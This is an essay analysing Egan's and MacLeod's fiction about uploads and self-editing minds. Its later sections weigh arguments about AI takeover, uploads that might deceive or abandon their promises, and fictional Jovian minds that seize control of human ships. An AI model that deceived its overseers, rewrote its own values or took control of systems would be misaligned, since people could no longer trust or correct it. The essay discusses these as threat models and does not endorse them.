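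At this stage Peer still limits how he changes himself. He has added to his memory but never erased anything from it, and one person has always taken responsibility for the result. Kate then asks him to make a second version of himself, which will stow away with hers in Durham's refuge. The idea frightens him. Unlike Riemann, who faced the same problem with the decanter and did not drink, Peer opens a menu of ready-made states of mind, picks the one labelled "clarity", and agrees.

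In the refuge, Peer has unlimited time and almost nothing outside himself to respond to. Farnell quotes the worry that sooner or later he will "come full circle" and find that he has done everything already. To prevent this, Peer has his exoself, the software that adjusts his mind from outside, give him a new passion at random intervals. For a while he is devoted to mathematics, and then just as devoted to carving table legs. He fills a warehouse with them and can't imagine anything more satisfying.

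Peer may not survive these changes as the same person. He did choose the arrangement, each version of him remembers the one before, and ordinary people also drop one enthusiasm and take up another. But a man who gives up chess for gardening usually has a reason his earlier self could have understood, such as loneliness or a lifelong liking for the outdoors. Peer goes from mathematics to table legs because of a random number, not because of anything the mathematician cared about. Only the decision to keep choosing at random stays constant, and a different person could have made that decision just as well.

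The woodworker's happiness doesn't help settle the question, because the exoself would have made him happy with whatever it picked. His happiness is no better evidence than Daphne's letter in "Learning to Be Me". Peer comes to think that he is an "endless series of people", connected by only the faintest memories, and he gives up the idea that there is a single "me". Farnell concludes that Peer has crossed the line from self-transformation into death. That seems fair if survival requires more than a chain of memories.

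Either way, this result counts against the argument that uploads would be safer than machines built from scratch. Someone who had known and trusted David Hawthorne would have no grounds for trusting the woodworker or guessing what he will want next. Moravec's uploads edit themselves under the pressure of competition, but Peer has no competitors and drifts further than they do. Yudkowsky later used Peer in his own arguments.

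Durham comes to a similar end. After about twenty-five lives he has had enough, and he rebuilds himself into what may be only a "software child" who has inherited his memories. Maria's Copy can't tell whether he has given himself the strength to go on or has died without saying so.

### A universe with no rent

Durham's refuge is supposed to free his customers from the computer market. The experiments on Paul lead him to believe that a Copy doesn't need a computer, an idea the novel calls the dust theory.

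In these experiments Paul counts to ten while Durham changes the way the machine calculates him. At first the machine computes the complete state of his brain every thousandth of a second, then every fifth of a second, and eventually only once every ten seconds. Paul feels slightly sick but notices no gaps. He still counts from one to ten when Durham has the machine compute the states out of order, first backwards, then with the odd-numbered states before the even, and finally with ten thousand states in a more or less random sequence.

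Paul decides that the order can't matter. If the computer produces his moments in the order D, B, C, E, A, he still lives through A, B, C, D, E. But then only the pattern of the computation seems to hold his experience together. Perhaps any events, scattered anywhere in space and time, would do as long as some arrangement of them encodes his next thought. These events are the dust. If the theory is true, a Copy's life doesn't end when its computer is shut down, because the dust contains the rest of that life.

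The Durham who visits Riemann in 2050 says he remembers going through the same cycle many times: being a Copy, being shut down, and waking in another life where his memories had some ordinary explanation. In this life the explanation is that he was mad. Riemann's staff discover that he spent ten years in a psychiatric hospital before surgeons operated on his brain in November 2045, so he was still a patient there in June, when Paul was apparently waking up in the flat.

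Durham's plan uses a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its present state and those of its neighbours. His grid acts as a computer that keeps building more of itself for ever, so its inhabitants will never run short of computing power. Yee (1995) explains in a review of the novel that Durham needs to run it for only a few minutes, at a slowdown of 250, with Copies of himself, Maria and sixteen rich clients inside. He then switches it off, and the inhabitants should carry on in the dust, because from their point of view a world that continues makes more sense than one that stops.

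To strengthen the case, Durham starts the grid in a "Garden of Eden" state, one that no earlier state could have produced, so anyone inside who traced their history back would arrive only at the launch. Maria fears he is organising a virtual version of Jonestown, where members of an American cult died in a mass suicide in 1978. Once the program has run, Durham kills himself. His clients wake in a city called Elysium, where computing is unlimited and free.

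### The Lambertians

Durham also put a planet in Elysium. It runs on the Autoverse, another cellular automaton, which Maria works on as a hobby. Each cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and a few rules of arithmetic update the numbers. These rules produce thirty-two kinds of atom, a working chemistry and a simple bacterium. Enthusiasts had tried for sixteen years to get the bacterium to evolve. Maria succeeded by feeding it a sugar it couldn't digest, until a mutant appeared that could. Durham paid her thirty thousand dollars to design a lifeless world and a first organism for it. Elysium can run this world, which nobody on Earth could have done.

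Maria has a low opinion of Copies as a form of life. Programmers wrote separate rules by hand for their neurons, their saliva and the paint on their walls. In the Autoverse, as in the real world, everything follows from one small set of basic rules.

Over the ages, intelligent insect-like creatures called Lambertians evolve on the planet. They think by swarming together. The people of Elysium decide to introduce themselves as the planet's creators, but the Lambertians reject the idea. They search instead for laws that explain their world without a creator, and succeed in finding them.

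This is fatal to Elysium, though in an ordinary simulation it would affect no one outside the planet. Elysium exists only to the extent that its observers can make sense of it. The Lambertians are observers too, and their explanation is better, so the rules of the Autoverse begin to override the rules of the grid that runs it. The grid stops growing and starts to collapse, and Maria's Copy escapes into a second Garden of Eden. Yee found it rather implausible that the Lambertians could think up a simpler account of the Autoverse than the one it was built on.

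Moravec had expected uploads to lose to artificial minds because uploads need more storage. Egan removed that disadvantage by giving everybody unlimited computing, but the uploads still lose. The Lambertians don't want anything that belongs to Elysium. As Farnell notes, they ruin it by doing good physics, without meaning any harm. Farnell reads this as favouring evolved life over copied humans, and thinks the Lambertians are better suited to living for ever. Egan never tells their later history, as Farnell admits, so the novel gives limited support for this conclusion.

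The episode has limited use as a warning about real machines, because a simulated insect can't override the program that runs it by disbelieving in the programmer. It does support a more modest warning that doesn't depend on the novel's dust theory. The Elysians let a new kind of mind develop for their own entertainment, assumed that it would accept their account of things, and had no plan for what to do if it didn't.

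### Trouble with the dust

In *The Dust Theory*, an FAQ he published in 2007 and revised in 2009, Egan says he takes the theory "not very seriously". He has never heard a convincing refutation on purely logical grounds, but he thinks the order of the universe is evidence against it. If every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, those in which the observer was surrounded by chaos would outnumber the orderly ones by billions to one. People should then find themselves in chaos, but they find themselves in a universe with simple, uniform laws. Egan had never managed to make this dissatisfaction with the theory precise, and he wrote the war between Elysium and the Autoverse to express it.

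Readers have also objected that the experiments could not work. If a rule f turns each state of the Copy into the next, the state after ten thousand steps is

x(10,000) = f(f(... f(x(0)) ...))

with f applied ten thousand times. For anything as complicated as a brain there is almost certainly no shortcut, so the computer can't produce Paul's last state first. Egan agrees. He kept the scenes because they were the simplest way to dramatise the idea, and he suggests a version that would be possible, in which the computer works out the intermediate states in a disguised form that no outsider could read. One reader told him about Hashlife, an algorithm that can leap over huge numbers of steps in a well-known cellular automaton called the Game of Life. Egan doubts that it would help much with a human body, because it speeds up only some patterns, and complex computations probably aren't among them.

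This is a more serious problem than it first appears. If the machine has to calculate Paul's ten seconds in the normal order before it can shuffle them, his experience of counting could belong entirely to that first calculation. The shuffled version might be only a rearranged recording, with no consciousness of its own.

Paul could not have reported anything else, because his final state, including his memory of having counted smoothly, follows from his starting state whatever happens in between. Egan concedes that the experiments prove nothing, and Paul tells Durham much the same during them.

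Other readers, including Hal Finney, had further criticisms. A common complaint is that the theory ignores the information needed to arrange the dust into a mind. If we can freely decide what each speck of dust stands for, a single zero and a single one are enough to encode every Copy who could ever exist. The information would then be in the rules for interpreting the dust, and nobody has explained where in the dust those rules are stored. One might also object that a real mind needs its states to cause one another. Egan answers that, according to the theory, causality is nothing more than the correlations between states.

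The mathematician Yair Glasner found a mistake in Durham's use of the Garden of Eden, a state of the grid that no earlier state can produce. A theorem of Edward Moore and John Myhill shows that a cellular automaton has such states only if it also has two different states that produce the same next state. Somebody who found the grid in that next state could not tell which of the two had come before. The Garden of Eden was supposed to give the Elysians a single possible past, but its existence guarantees that some states have more than one, so Durham might not be able to trace his way back to the launch.

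The novel's account of copying, rent and self-editing would be the same if the dust theory were false and Durham were simply mad. The theory does matter to his clients, because it is the only way any Copy can escape paying rent. Durham asked them for two million ecus (the European currency unit, which came before the euro) for a place in the refuge. If the theory is false, they bought a few minutes of computing at a slowdown of 250, which is about a second of life, and the versions of them inside the grid then stopped.

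Egan's own chief regret about the book is that he treated the evolution of intelligent life in the Autoverse as an attractive idea. Durham spends hundreds of pages planning his planet, and his stated worry is whether life there will become complex enough. Some years later, Egan realised that anyone who really evolved such life would have to be "utterly morally bankrupt". Billions of sentient creatures would have to live, struggle and die to get from microbes to the Lambertians. Humanity's ancestors went through the same thing, but that doesn't give anyone the right to inflict it on others. Egan thought that people might soon try to evolve artificial intelligence by breeding and killing sentient programs, and that an AI with such a history would be entitled to despise its makers. In 2008 he published a story about a billionaire who attempts this and a researcher who refuses to help.

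## Diaspora and Schild's Ladder: uploads that can rewrite their values

Many of the Copies in *Permutation City* are horrified to wake up as software. Egan's *Diaspora* (1997) opens in 2975, when people have lived as software for nine centuries and consider it normal. He told Marisa O'Keeffe in 1998 that he had wanted to explore the possibilities without giving his characters "an existential crisis every five minutes". They pay no rent for their computers, which are fast. But they can edit their own minds as freely as Peer did, and the results affect a whole civilisation.

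### Why the polises are peaceful

In a review of *Diaspora*, Yee (2000) sorted the novel's people into three branches. Fleshers still have biological bodies. Some, called statics, have stayed close to the ancestral form, while others, called exuberants, have altered themselves, sometimes drastically. Gleisners are minds in humanoid robots. Citizens live as software in a polis, a community that runs on its own computer. Konishi, the polis where the story begins, lies two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra and has backups all over the solar system.

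Citizens think about 800 times faster than fleshers. A year of experience takes the richest Copies in *Permutation City* seventeen real years, but a citizen gets through one in eleven hours. When Yatima and Inoshiro, two young citizens of Konishi, borrow abandoned gleisner bodies and visit a flesher community in Atlanta, they have to slow down to hold a conversation. For every day they spend there, their friends at home live through more than two years. (Most citizens are neither male nor female, and Egan refers to them as "ve".)

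Citizens rarely fight, partly because they can do little to harm one another. The polis's operating system prevents outside programs from altering a citizen's mind, so Hanson's pirates would have to break the whole polis before they could torture anyone's duplicates. Each polis also has a charter that sets out its way of life, and some charters encourage citizens to live in simulated worlds while others encourage them to stay in touch with the physical one. People who disagree about how to live can move to another polis instead of fighting over a single government.

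The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, recommending the novel in Five Books' *Books by Greg Egan*, pointed out that its people have no significant scarcity and can alter their own values. He says they face "the existentialists' question in its purest form", which is what kind of life to want.

Egan left out the years when this peace would have been hardest to achieve. In 2009 he told Russell Blackford that if cheap uploading arrived in ten years, the upheaval could make a century of ordinary bloodshed "look like a walk in the park". The abundance also needs explaining, because citizens can clone themselves, and a polis whose citizens wanted as many copies as possible could fill any amount of hardware and come looking for more. Egan mostly relies on nobody wanting that. The peace therefore depends on what citizens value, which they can change whenever they like.

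### A citizen with no original

In *Orphanogenesis*, the novel's opening chapter, Egan (1997) described the creation of Yatima, who has no parents and is not a copy of anyone. The polis of Konishi grows its children from mind seeds, strings of instructions that its founders first translated from human DNA. A seed has a billion fields, each holding one of sixty-four codes. In some fields, only one code produces a working mind. In others, the polis has found several safe codes, and the choice affects temperament, taste or fine details of wiring. In the rest, nobody has tried changing the current code.

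In *Diaspora*, a program called the conceptory creates children. It usually follows the parents' wishes, but about once every thirty years it creates an orphan, partly to find out what untried codes do. It picks the orphan's traits at random, then puts random codes into a thousand of the untested fields. Growing the mind is the only reliable way to learn the effects, because fifteen million subprograms interact and any simulation accurate enough to predict the resulting mind would itself be that mind.

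The seed copies itself across a block of memory, and each copy carries out different instructions depending on the data around it, as cells in an embryo become skin or nerve. Meaningless pulses then run through the new networks, and connections survive where enough pulses arrive together. The half-formed mind starts taking images from the polis library and learns to expect an antelope when it sees a lion. After about eight minutes of real time, it knows ten thousand words and can narrate what it sees, but it does not know that it exists.

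It learns this from three citizens who play naming games with it. It builds models of what each of them wants and believes, and another model of an odd fourth citizen who moves whenever it does. Eventually its model of the fourth citizen's thoughts turns out to duplicate its own thoughts, and the duplicate drops away. "I know what I'm thinking," says Yatima. The conceptory has tested this mind for self-awareness more than five thousand times. Now the mind passes, and the conceptory gives up all control over it.

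Until that moment, the conceptory could have stopped the process at any sign of damage. The orphan was already getting bored and looking for company, so the rule does more to ease the citizens' consciences than to protect the orphan. Afterwards, nobody may touch Yatima's mind without permission. A citizen who goes mad may be too confused to ask for help, or even to choose death, and could suffer for teratau. One teratau is about thirty-two years in the outside world and some 25,000 years to a citizen. Konishi accepts this risk as part of autonomy, which includes "an inalienable right to madness and suffering".

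The argument that uploads would be safer than machines built from scratch only partly applies to Yatima. Nobody knew Yatima as a human beforehand, and on Hanson's definition Yatima is an AI. But the seed's design comes from human DNA, and Yatima grows up among people whose kindness and teasing shape Yatima's character. Egan evidently thought this was enough to make a person, and Yatima turns out loyal, curious and rather cautious. The conceptory checks only for sanity, though, so if an unlucky set of codes produced someone sane but cruel, Konishi's citizens would not find out until that person had become one of them.

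### The Bridgers

Minds that can change without limit may stop understanding one another, and among the fleshers this has already happened. Some exuberants, the dream apes, have bred out their own capacity for language. The Bridgers, a community in Atlanta, try to hold the species together by altering themselves by small amounts in many directions. A static can then talk to a Bridger, who can talk to a slightly stranger Bridger, and so on, until the chain reaches an exuberant the static would never have understood.

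Such a chain keeps strangers in contact without giving them a common language. If each link passed on 95 per cent of the meaning (an invented figure), ten links would pass on about 60 per cent. The chain also needs people willing to spend their lives as go-betweens, with few neighbours who think quite as they do. Still, it is one of the more practical ideas in the novel, and Egan uses it again when Orlando, a Bridger who becomes a citizen, later makes a series of clones of himself, each less human than the one before, so that the last can communicate with aliens from a universe with five dimensions of space.

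### A true warning that sounds like a threat

In 2996 a gleisner on the Moon notices that two neutron stars, the very dense remains of dead stars, are about to collide. According to known physics, they should have orbited each other for millions more years. In four days a burst of gamma rays will hit the Earth and ruin its atmosphere. The polises will be safe. Yatima and Inoshiro go back to Atlanta in their robot bodies to warn the fleshers and offer to upload them.

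Many fleshers suspect that the citizens have made up the burst as a pretext for forcing them into the polises. The suspicion is wrong but understandable. The visitors are warning of something impossible according to known physics, their evidence comes from instruments the fleshers don't control, and their remedy is for everyone to become like them. The process also looks dreadful. One of the library images that Yatima saw as an orphan was of a naked person "disintegrating beneath a grey swarm of nanomachines". If a flesher gave the astronomers one chance in a million of being so badly wrong about the stars, and gave the polises one chance in ten thousand of plotting something, a plot would seem a hundred times likelier than the burst.

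In *Recovered Writing*, an essay on artificial self-creation in Egan's fiction, Ellis described the response as "derision and revulsion". The mission saves only a few dying people, whom the visitors upload without asking. It is hard to blame them, but this shows the fleshers had guessed correctly that citizens would upload people without consent if they thought the reason was good enough.

Four days was far too little time to earn anyone's trust. The first visit to Atlanta had been twenty-one years earlier, or nearly 17,000 years for a citizen running at full speed. Konishi's citizens, mostly absorbed in mathematics and art, had made little effort to keep in touch.

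This is the practical case against withdrawing into private worlds. When Carlos Pavón asked Egan in 1998 about the solipsists of Ashton-Laval, another polis, Egan answered that there were dangerous extremes in both directions, because a mind that ignores the physical world is at risk from it, but abstract thought may be the key to understanding the danger. In the novel, the outward-looking polis Carter-Zimmerman sends copies of itself to other stars to find out what went wrong with physics. It learns that a much larger burst is coming, one that not even a polis could survive. A citizen who had stopped caring about anything outside the polis would be as helpless and as hard to warn as the fleshers were.

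### Inoshiro's outlook

Inoshiro, who saw people die in Atlanta, copes with the memory by adopting new values. Citizens do this with outlooks, which are ready-made packages of values and tastes. An outlook runs as a program in the citizen's exoself and keeps adjusting the mind to maintain those values and tastes, much as the teacher kept the jewel matched to the brain.

Yatima has tried an outlook before, when Inoshiro offered a temporary one that would help them both appreciate a work of art. Yatima was nervous about it and felt the balance of everything in the mind shift slightly. When Yatima reported, "I'm still myself. I think," Inoshiro replied, "Pity."

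After the burst, Inoshiro chooses to run an old outlook that imposes what Egan calls a "hermetically sealed package of beliefs" about the self and the pointlessness of striving. Nobody running it can reconsider those beliefs or be argued out of them. Yatima comes to plead and finds Inoshiro serene. "What you are now is not Inoshiro," Yatima thinks, but can do nothing, because the rule that protects citizens from being enslaved also prevents anyone from rescuing Inoshiro. Reloading an old backup would only create a second Inoshiro alongside the contented one.

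A mind that has changed its values approves of the change, whether it was a recovery or a disaster. Inoshiro's contentment, like Peer's delight in table legs, therefore doesn't show that the change was good. Someone who has given up gambling is also glad about it, and also judges the old life by the new standards. It is more useful to ask whether the earlier self would have agreed with a clear head, and whether the later self can still take in a reason to change back. Inoshiro made the decision while grieving and can no longer take in such a reason.

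A citizen could try to guard against this by instructing the exoself to remove any outlook after a year. But the exoself follows the citizen's current instructions, so a citizen changed by an outlook could cancel the removal.

### "Axiomatic"

Egan had already tried out a time limit in his short story "Axiomatic" (1990). Mark Carver wants to kill the man who murdered his wife, Amy, but he believes that human life is sacred, and no amount of hatred will make him act against that belief. So he buys an implant that rewires part of his brain to make him believe that human life is nothing special, and sets it to wear off after three days. The manufacturers modelled the wiring on real people's brains, so Carver will get the conviction itself, with all its consequences.

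The implant goes further than he intended. He concludes that if human life is nothing special, then neither was Amy's, and his love and grief have been a joke. He feels "drunk with relief", and he kills the man. After the three days his old beliefs come back, but he remembers how peaceful it was without them. He decides to buy the implant again, this time for life. Part of him still finds the idea repugnant, but he says that "won't last".

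Carver's precaution was sensible, but it failed because he still remembered enjoying the implant's effects on his beliefs after they wore off. He had also assumed that he could remove one scruple without changing the rest of his character, but his feelings for his wife depended on the same belief as that scruple.

Ellis judged both cases by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of free will. People have ordinary desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and desires about their desires, such as wanting not to want one. Frankfurt held that their will is free if they can have the will they want. Carver wanted to be able to want to kill, so he was exercising his freedom when he bought the implant. Ellis thought Inoshiro had done something worse. Carver could still become someone else, but the sealed outlook ruled out any further change in Inoshiro, which Ellis thought left Inoshiro less than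 a full person.

That distinction seems weaker than Ellis made it out to be, since Carver's second implant is permanent. Frankfurt's test also works poorly for an outlook thorough enough to change desires about desires. Afterwards Inoshiro has exactly the will that Inoshiro wants, so if something went wrong, it happened when Inoshiro chose the outlook.

Like Peer, Inoshiro and Carver were under no pressure from competitors. Inoshiro wanted to stop hurting, and Carver wanted revenge. Anyone who relies on an upload's human conscience is assuming that the upload will never want to remove it, even briefly.

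### Carrying an arrow round a globe

*Schild's Ladder* (Egan, 2002) returns to the problem with a much more careful character than Inoshiro. Cass, a physicist, has had herself transmitted 370 light-years to carry out an experiment. She insists on having a body, although her hosts have room only for one two millimetres high, and she refuses the comforts of simulated worlds. In an age when people can turn into anything, she thinks, "the only way to maintain an identity was to draw your own boundaries". But she also believes that anyone who stopped asking whether the boundaries were in the right place might as well have no choices at all. She worries both that she will give in to temptation and that her principles will come to seem like "masochistic nonsense".

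After five years they nearly do. Her hosts invite her to watch the experiment from inside, by running a clone of her mind on a nuclear processor that will destroy itself within trillionths of a second. She refuses, then changes her mind minutes later, because going home unchanged would be "a kind of death". Her earlier self might have disapproved but could have followed the reasoning, and she can still regret the decision. The clone discovers that the experiment has created a new kind of empty space, which is expanding and will swallow inhabited worlds. Cass's only backup is on Earth and dates from before the journey, so it will restore her as she was before she became more flexible.

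The title of *Schild's Ladder* refers to a different way of thinking about change. Tchicaya, a nine-year-old boy who expects to outlive the stars, is afraid he will become someone else along the way. His father responds by explaining how to carry an arrow across a curved surface.

You can directly compare the directions of two arrows in different places on flat paper, but not on a globe. A traveller on a globe can instead move an arrow in short steps, keeping it as nearly parallel to its previous position as the surface allows. Mathematicians call this parallel transport. Schild's ladder is a method of doing it using only midpoints and the straightest available lines, which on a globe are arcs of great circles.

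Suppose the arrow runs from A to its tip at X, and the traveller wants to move it to a nearby point B. Draw a line from X to B and mark its midpoint, M. Draw a second line from A to M and continue it for the same distance again, to Y. The new arrow runs from B to Y. On flat paper this works perfectly, because

M = (X + B)/2, so Y = 2M − A = X + B − A, and Y − B = X − A.

On a curved surface it is approximate, and it gets better as the steps get shorter.

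Now suppose a traveller carries an arrow round a triangle that covers one eighth of a globe. The traveller starts on the equator at longitude 0°, with the arrow pointing north, and walks a quarter of the way round the equator, to 90° east. The arrow still points north, at right angles to the path. The traveller then walks up to the North Pole with the arrow pointing straight ahead. At the pole it points down the far side of the globe, towards 90° west. The traveller walks back down the 0° meridian without twisting the arrow, which now points to the right. At the equator it points west. It has turned by 90 degrees, although the traveller kept it straight at every step.

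For a sphere of radius r, the angle of the turn is the area inside the loop divided by r²:

(4πr²/8) / r² = π/2, or 90 degrees.

A loop that enclosed a hundredth of the globe would turn the arrow by only about seven degrees.

Tchicaya's father tells him that he will never stop changing, but that he needn't just drift. Each day he can carry the person he has been into new experiences as faithfully as possible. Where he ends up will depend on his route. The same is true of copies. If two travellers leave the same starting point with identical arrows and meet at the pole, one having walked straight up the 0° meridian and the other having gone by way of 90° east, their arrows will be at right angles, even though both carried them faithfully.

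By this standard, Inoshiro threw the arrow away and picked up another instead of carrying it. The idea is probably more comforting to an upload than to the people who have to trust one. Tchicaya may be satisfied if he has changed honestly, but his neighbours care what values he ends up with, and enough honest changes can lead to any values at all.

The comparison is also imperfect, because nothing determines the most faithful response to a bereavement or a new friend as definitely as the shape of the globe determines how to keep an arrow parallel. Tchicaya has to judge each step by values that earlier steps have already changed.

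### A mind that doesn't branch

Cass also objects to the nuclear processor because it would split her into many versions. According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch of reality. If a decision depends on such events, a person who resists a temptation in one branch gives in to it in another. Cass normally avoids this because her mind runs on a Qusp, or quantum singleton processor.

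In *Singleton* (Egan, 2002), a story from the same year, an Australian physicist called Ben invents it. As a student, Ben almost walks away from two men beating a kitchen hand, then turns back and helps save him. Years later he can't stop thinking about the versions of himself who kept walking.

His processor is cut off from its surroundings during each step of a calculation. While isolated, it can pass through a mixture of possibilities, but it reconnects only after settling on one. A mind running on it therefore makes the same choice in every branch where it faces the same situation. The rest of the world still branches, so a mind that looks at a bird will split into versions that saw the bird do different things.

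Ben tests the Qusp with a simulated mouse in a maze. The mouse takes the same path in ten thousand trials with the shielding on, but its path varies when the shielding is off. To find out whether the mouse is taking many paths at once, he connects the unshielded Qusp to a second quantum computer that stands in for the outside world and examines the two machines together. Their joint state is consistent with the mouse having taken hundreds of routes. If it had taken only one, the machines would pass this test about one time in a hundred, and twice in a row one time in ten thousand. When he turns the shielding back on, the results are consistent with a mouse that never split.

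Ben may not need the Qusp. Engineers already design digital computers so that random disturbances almost never flip a bit, and a program given the same inputs does the same thing each time. An upload on ordinary hardware should therefore make the same decision in nearly every branch, unless someone gives it a source of randomness.

A Qusp also doesn't make anyone's choices good. If Inoshiro had run on one, every version of Inoshiro in that situation would have picked the sealed outlook. Ben builds the device for his daughter, Helen, an AI grown from her parents' genetic data. As a teenager she resents it and calls herself "Daddy's little silver bullet", made to end his fears. But she turns down his offers to disable the shielding, and as an adult she is glad to have it.

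### Why no AI takes over

Helen is no danger to anyone. The law gives her no rights, and after she runs away from home a man chains her up on a barge and sells access to her. In "Singleton", Egan considered the opposite possibility, that AIs could endanger humans, and dismissed it. Ben's colleague Maria predicts that each generation of free AIs will design a cleverer one, until "we're like ants to them". Another colleague, Carlos, calls this a fallacy, because being able to make the comparison doesn't prove that anything could be as far above humans as humans are above ants. Ben adds that the Qusp runs no faster than a brain and that Helen's kind of AI is only human development translated into software, so such AIs would be no better than he is at designing their successors. Jun points out that they would also be immortal.

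Ben's answer is reasonable for Helen, but it depends on how her makers built her. Citizens in *Diaspora* think 800 times faster than fleshers, can clone themselves and can alter their own abilities. A thousand clones of one good engineer could do 800,000 years of work in a year.

Egan gave Blackford a more general argument in 2009. Any computer that can perform a few basic operations can carry out any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and storage. His 1988 Amiga could do whatever his 2008 iMac did, if he had the patience to keep swapping floppy disks. He suspected that the same is true of minds, and that people could understand anything a billion-year-old alien had to say, given enough time and a very large notebook. He said that transhumanists who thought it overwhelmingly likely that a program would rewrite itself into omnipotence were "waving their hands at close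 to the speed of light".

Egan may be right that humans could understand anything in the end, but that has little to do with who would win a conflict. He made an exception for "responding to external events in real time", which the Amiga couldn't do as well, and a conflict consists of such events. A flesher with a notebook might eventually work out what a hostile polis had planned, but the polis would have carried out the plan long before then.

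The mind seeds of *Diaspora* suggest a better reason for expecting slow progress. If the only way to find out what an untried change does is to grow the mind, then making cleverer minds takes experiments, and some will produce damaged people. Konishi cares about this, so it risks only one orphan every thirty years or so. A polis that didn't care could grow thousands of seeds side by side, get each one thinking in eight minutes and keep the best ones.

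Egan makes it believable that very fast minds could leave everyone else alone, as long as they wanted little that others had. He doesn't explain why the citizens of every polis would keep wanting so little for nine hundred years, even though any of them can change what they want by running a program.

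## Ken MacLeod's Fall Revolution novels: war with uploads that outgrew humanity

The Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod imagined uploads who think at least as fast as the citizens of *Diaspora*, who could overrun the fleshers but never want to. MacLeod's uploads were already greedy and ambitious before they left their bodies. His Fall Revolution series began with *The Star Fraction* in 1995 and ended with *The Sky Road* in 1999. In the two novels between, *The Stone Canal* (1996) and *The Cassini Division* (1998), the uploads grow far beyond human and end up at war with everyone else.

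### Captive minds in working machines

*The Stone Canal* is about Jonathan Wilde and David Reid, student radicals in 1970s Glasgow who fall out over politics and a woman. Centuries later, Wilde wakes beside a canal on New Mars, a colony at the far end of a wormhole, and remembers dying on Earth. His only companion is a robot, Jay-Dub, that says it made him. Jay-Dub turns out to be Wilde too, whom SFBook's *The Stone Canal* describes as "stuck in a robots body". Reid runs the colony and keeps a copy of Wilde's wife.

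MacLeod holds back the explanation until the last sixty pages, which Allbery (2023), in *The Stone Canal, by Ken MacLeod*, thought by far the best part of the book. Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, pieced together the history from the later novel for the Extropians list. While Earth was collapsing, the people in space split between those who wanted to help it and the Outwarders, who "only cared about conquering the universe for selfish glory". The Outwarders seized resources, killed many of their rivals and uploaded others as slaves. Near Jupiter they took a moon apart and built the wormhole, using millions of copies for the dirty work.

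The copies work as control software. A construction robot needs software that can see, plan and cope with surprises, and copying a person who already does these things avoids having to write it. This applies Hanson's point that a mind can be ported without being understood, but the people doing it have no scruples. The copied workers draw no wages and can't resign. At one point they receive sex slaves, who are also captive minds, and Wilde's becomes his loyal companion. Unlike Egan's Copies, which were too slow for most jobs, MacLeod's uploads are excellent workers, but they own neither themselves nor the machines they run on.

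Some Outwarders upload themselves willingly and become the "fast folk". They speed up their thinking, merge into creatures as large as a million human minds, and do engineering that contradicts known physics. Then they lose interest in the outside world and sink into virtual reality. The humans inherit a wormhole they don't know how to steer through. The narrator of *The Cassini Division* describes decades of sending probes into it and "none whatsoever of any coming back" (Goodreads, *The Cassini Division Quotes*).

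### Computers that can't catch a virus

The minds on Jupiter also broadcast viruses that shut down almost every computer on Earth. In a review of *The Cassini Division*, Allbery notes that plagues, politics and religious fundamentalism also contributed to the collapse that followed. By the twenty-fourth century Earth has recovered. About thirty billion people live without money in the Solar Union, an anarchist and socialist society, and use mechanical computers with parts a few nanometres across.

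These machines are slower than electronic ones but much harder to infect. An ordinary computer keeps its programs and data in the same memory, so a hostile signal that arrives as data can run as a program. Allbery calls the Union's computers "non-Von-Neumann machines", meaning they don't follow this design. The Union has also given up radio.

The Cassini Division is the military force that guards Jupiter and destroys anything that rises out of its atmosphere. S. J. Van Sickle, a member of the Extropians list, quoted the novel's description of the Division as "in our anarchy, the nearest we came to a state".

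### Ellen's argument for striking first

Ellen May Ngwethu, one of the Division's leaders and the novel's narrator, wants to destroy the Jovians. She has two arguments for doing so, one of which would be enough on its own.

Ellen believes that uploads have no inner life. To her, a mind running on a machine is only a simulation of a person, as Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division* explains. She does let the Division record her mind before dangerous missions, but only so that it can load the recording into a cloned body if she dies, and she accepts that the result would be a copy of her. Her position is odd but consistent, because she thinks a recording produces a person only when it is loaded into a living body. Penrose's doubt about uploads mattered mainly to a patient considering the operation, but for Ellen, whether killing a planet full of minds is murder depends on it.

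She also believes that no agreement with the Jovians could be safe. Sullivan explained her reasoning on the Extropians list in October 2000: nobody could ever tell whether they were honest or "deep lying and planning to turn". An honest Jovian would be nearly as worrying, because a mind that can rewrite itself can make a sincere promise and later remove its wish to keep it. Minds running at a thousand times human speed would experience more than eighty years in the month after signing a treaty, and by then they might have changed beyond recognition.

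The arithmetic of waiting seems to favour her. Suppose the Jovians had only a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile in any year (an invented figure). The chance that they would do so at some point in two centuries would be

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.87.

But this assumes that the risk never falls as the two sides get used to each other. It also leaves out the risk that the attack might fail and provoke the war it was meant to prevent. And the Jovians could make the same calculation about the Division, with better evidence, since the Division has been shooting at them for about a century.

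Ellen distrusts promises from humans as well as uploads. The Solar Union lives by a creed called the true knowledge, according to which "Might makes right, and power makes freedom". People cooperate when they share interests and may fight when they don't, so no promise binds anybody once the interests behind it change. Humans can keep the peace among themselves because none of them is strong enough to win easily, but the Jovians might become that strong in an afternoon. Sullivan thought Ellen would be suspicious of the Jovians even if they were peaceful, simply because they were more capable than humans, and this is probably the real basis of her case.

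### The evidence against her

MacLeod had already undermined the claim about inner life before Ellen made it. For half of *The Stone Canal*, the reader follows a Wilde who is himself a copy, and Broderick recalled on the Extropians list that one of the benign artificial minds narrates the novel. Dee Model, an android who looks like Wilde's wife, runs away from her owner, Reid, and abolitionists help her argue in court for her freedom. Grossberg, in *Identity, anarchy, robots with rights and space colonization*, points to the questions of identity, rights and ownership that arise when somebody can run several copies of one personality.

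Ellen is later uploaded for a while, and this more direct evidence makes her realise that she was wrong. A determined sceptic could reply that she remembers having been conscious only because the machine gave her those memories, as Paul might remember counting to ten in *Permutation City*. But Ellen would then have to apply the same standard to everyone she knows, which she has never done.

Her discovery that the Jovians are conscious doesn't stop the war, because the true knowledge permits her to destroy a conscious enemy too. Andrew Lias, another member of the list, noted that she comes to agree that destroying the posthumans amounts to genocide, but that this neither stops her nor makes her mourn.

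### A ship taken over

In *The Cassini Division*, Ellen wants to bomb the Jovians rather than talk to them, but she loses the debate, according to Yee (2003), and the Division makes contact. The Jovians seem reasonable. When the Division asks them to stop the viruses and explain how to navigate the wormhole, they do both.

Ellen travels to New Mars, where the capitalist colonists see the Jovians as customers. They ignore her warnings and send ships to trade. Something from Jupiter takes control of the ships, and the Division responds by killing every mind on Jupiter. Publishers Weekly's review, *The Cassini Division* (1999), mentions comets used as superweapons in the fighting.

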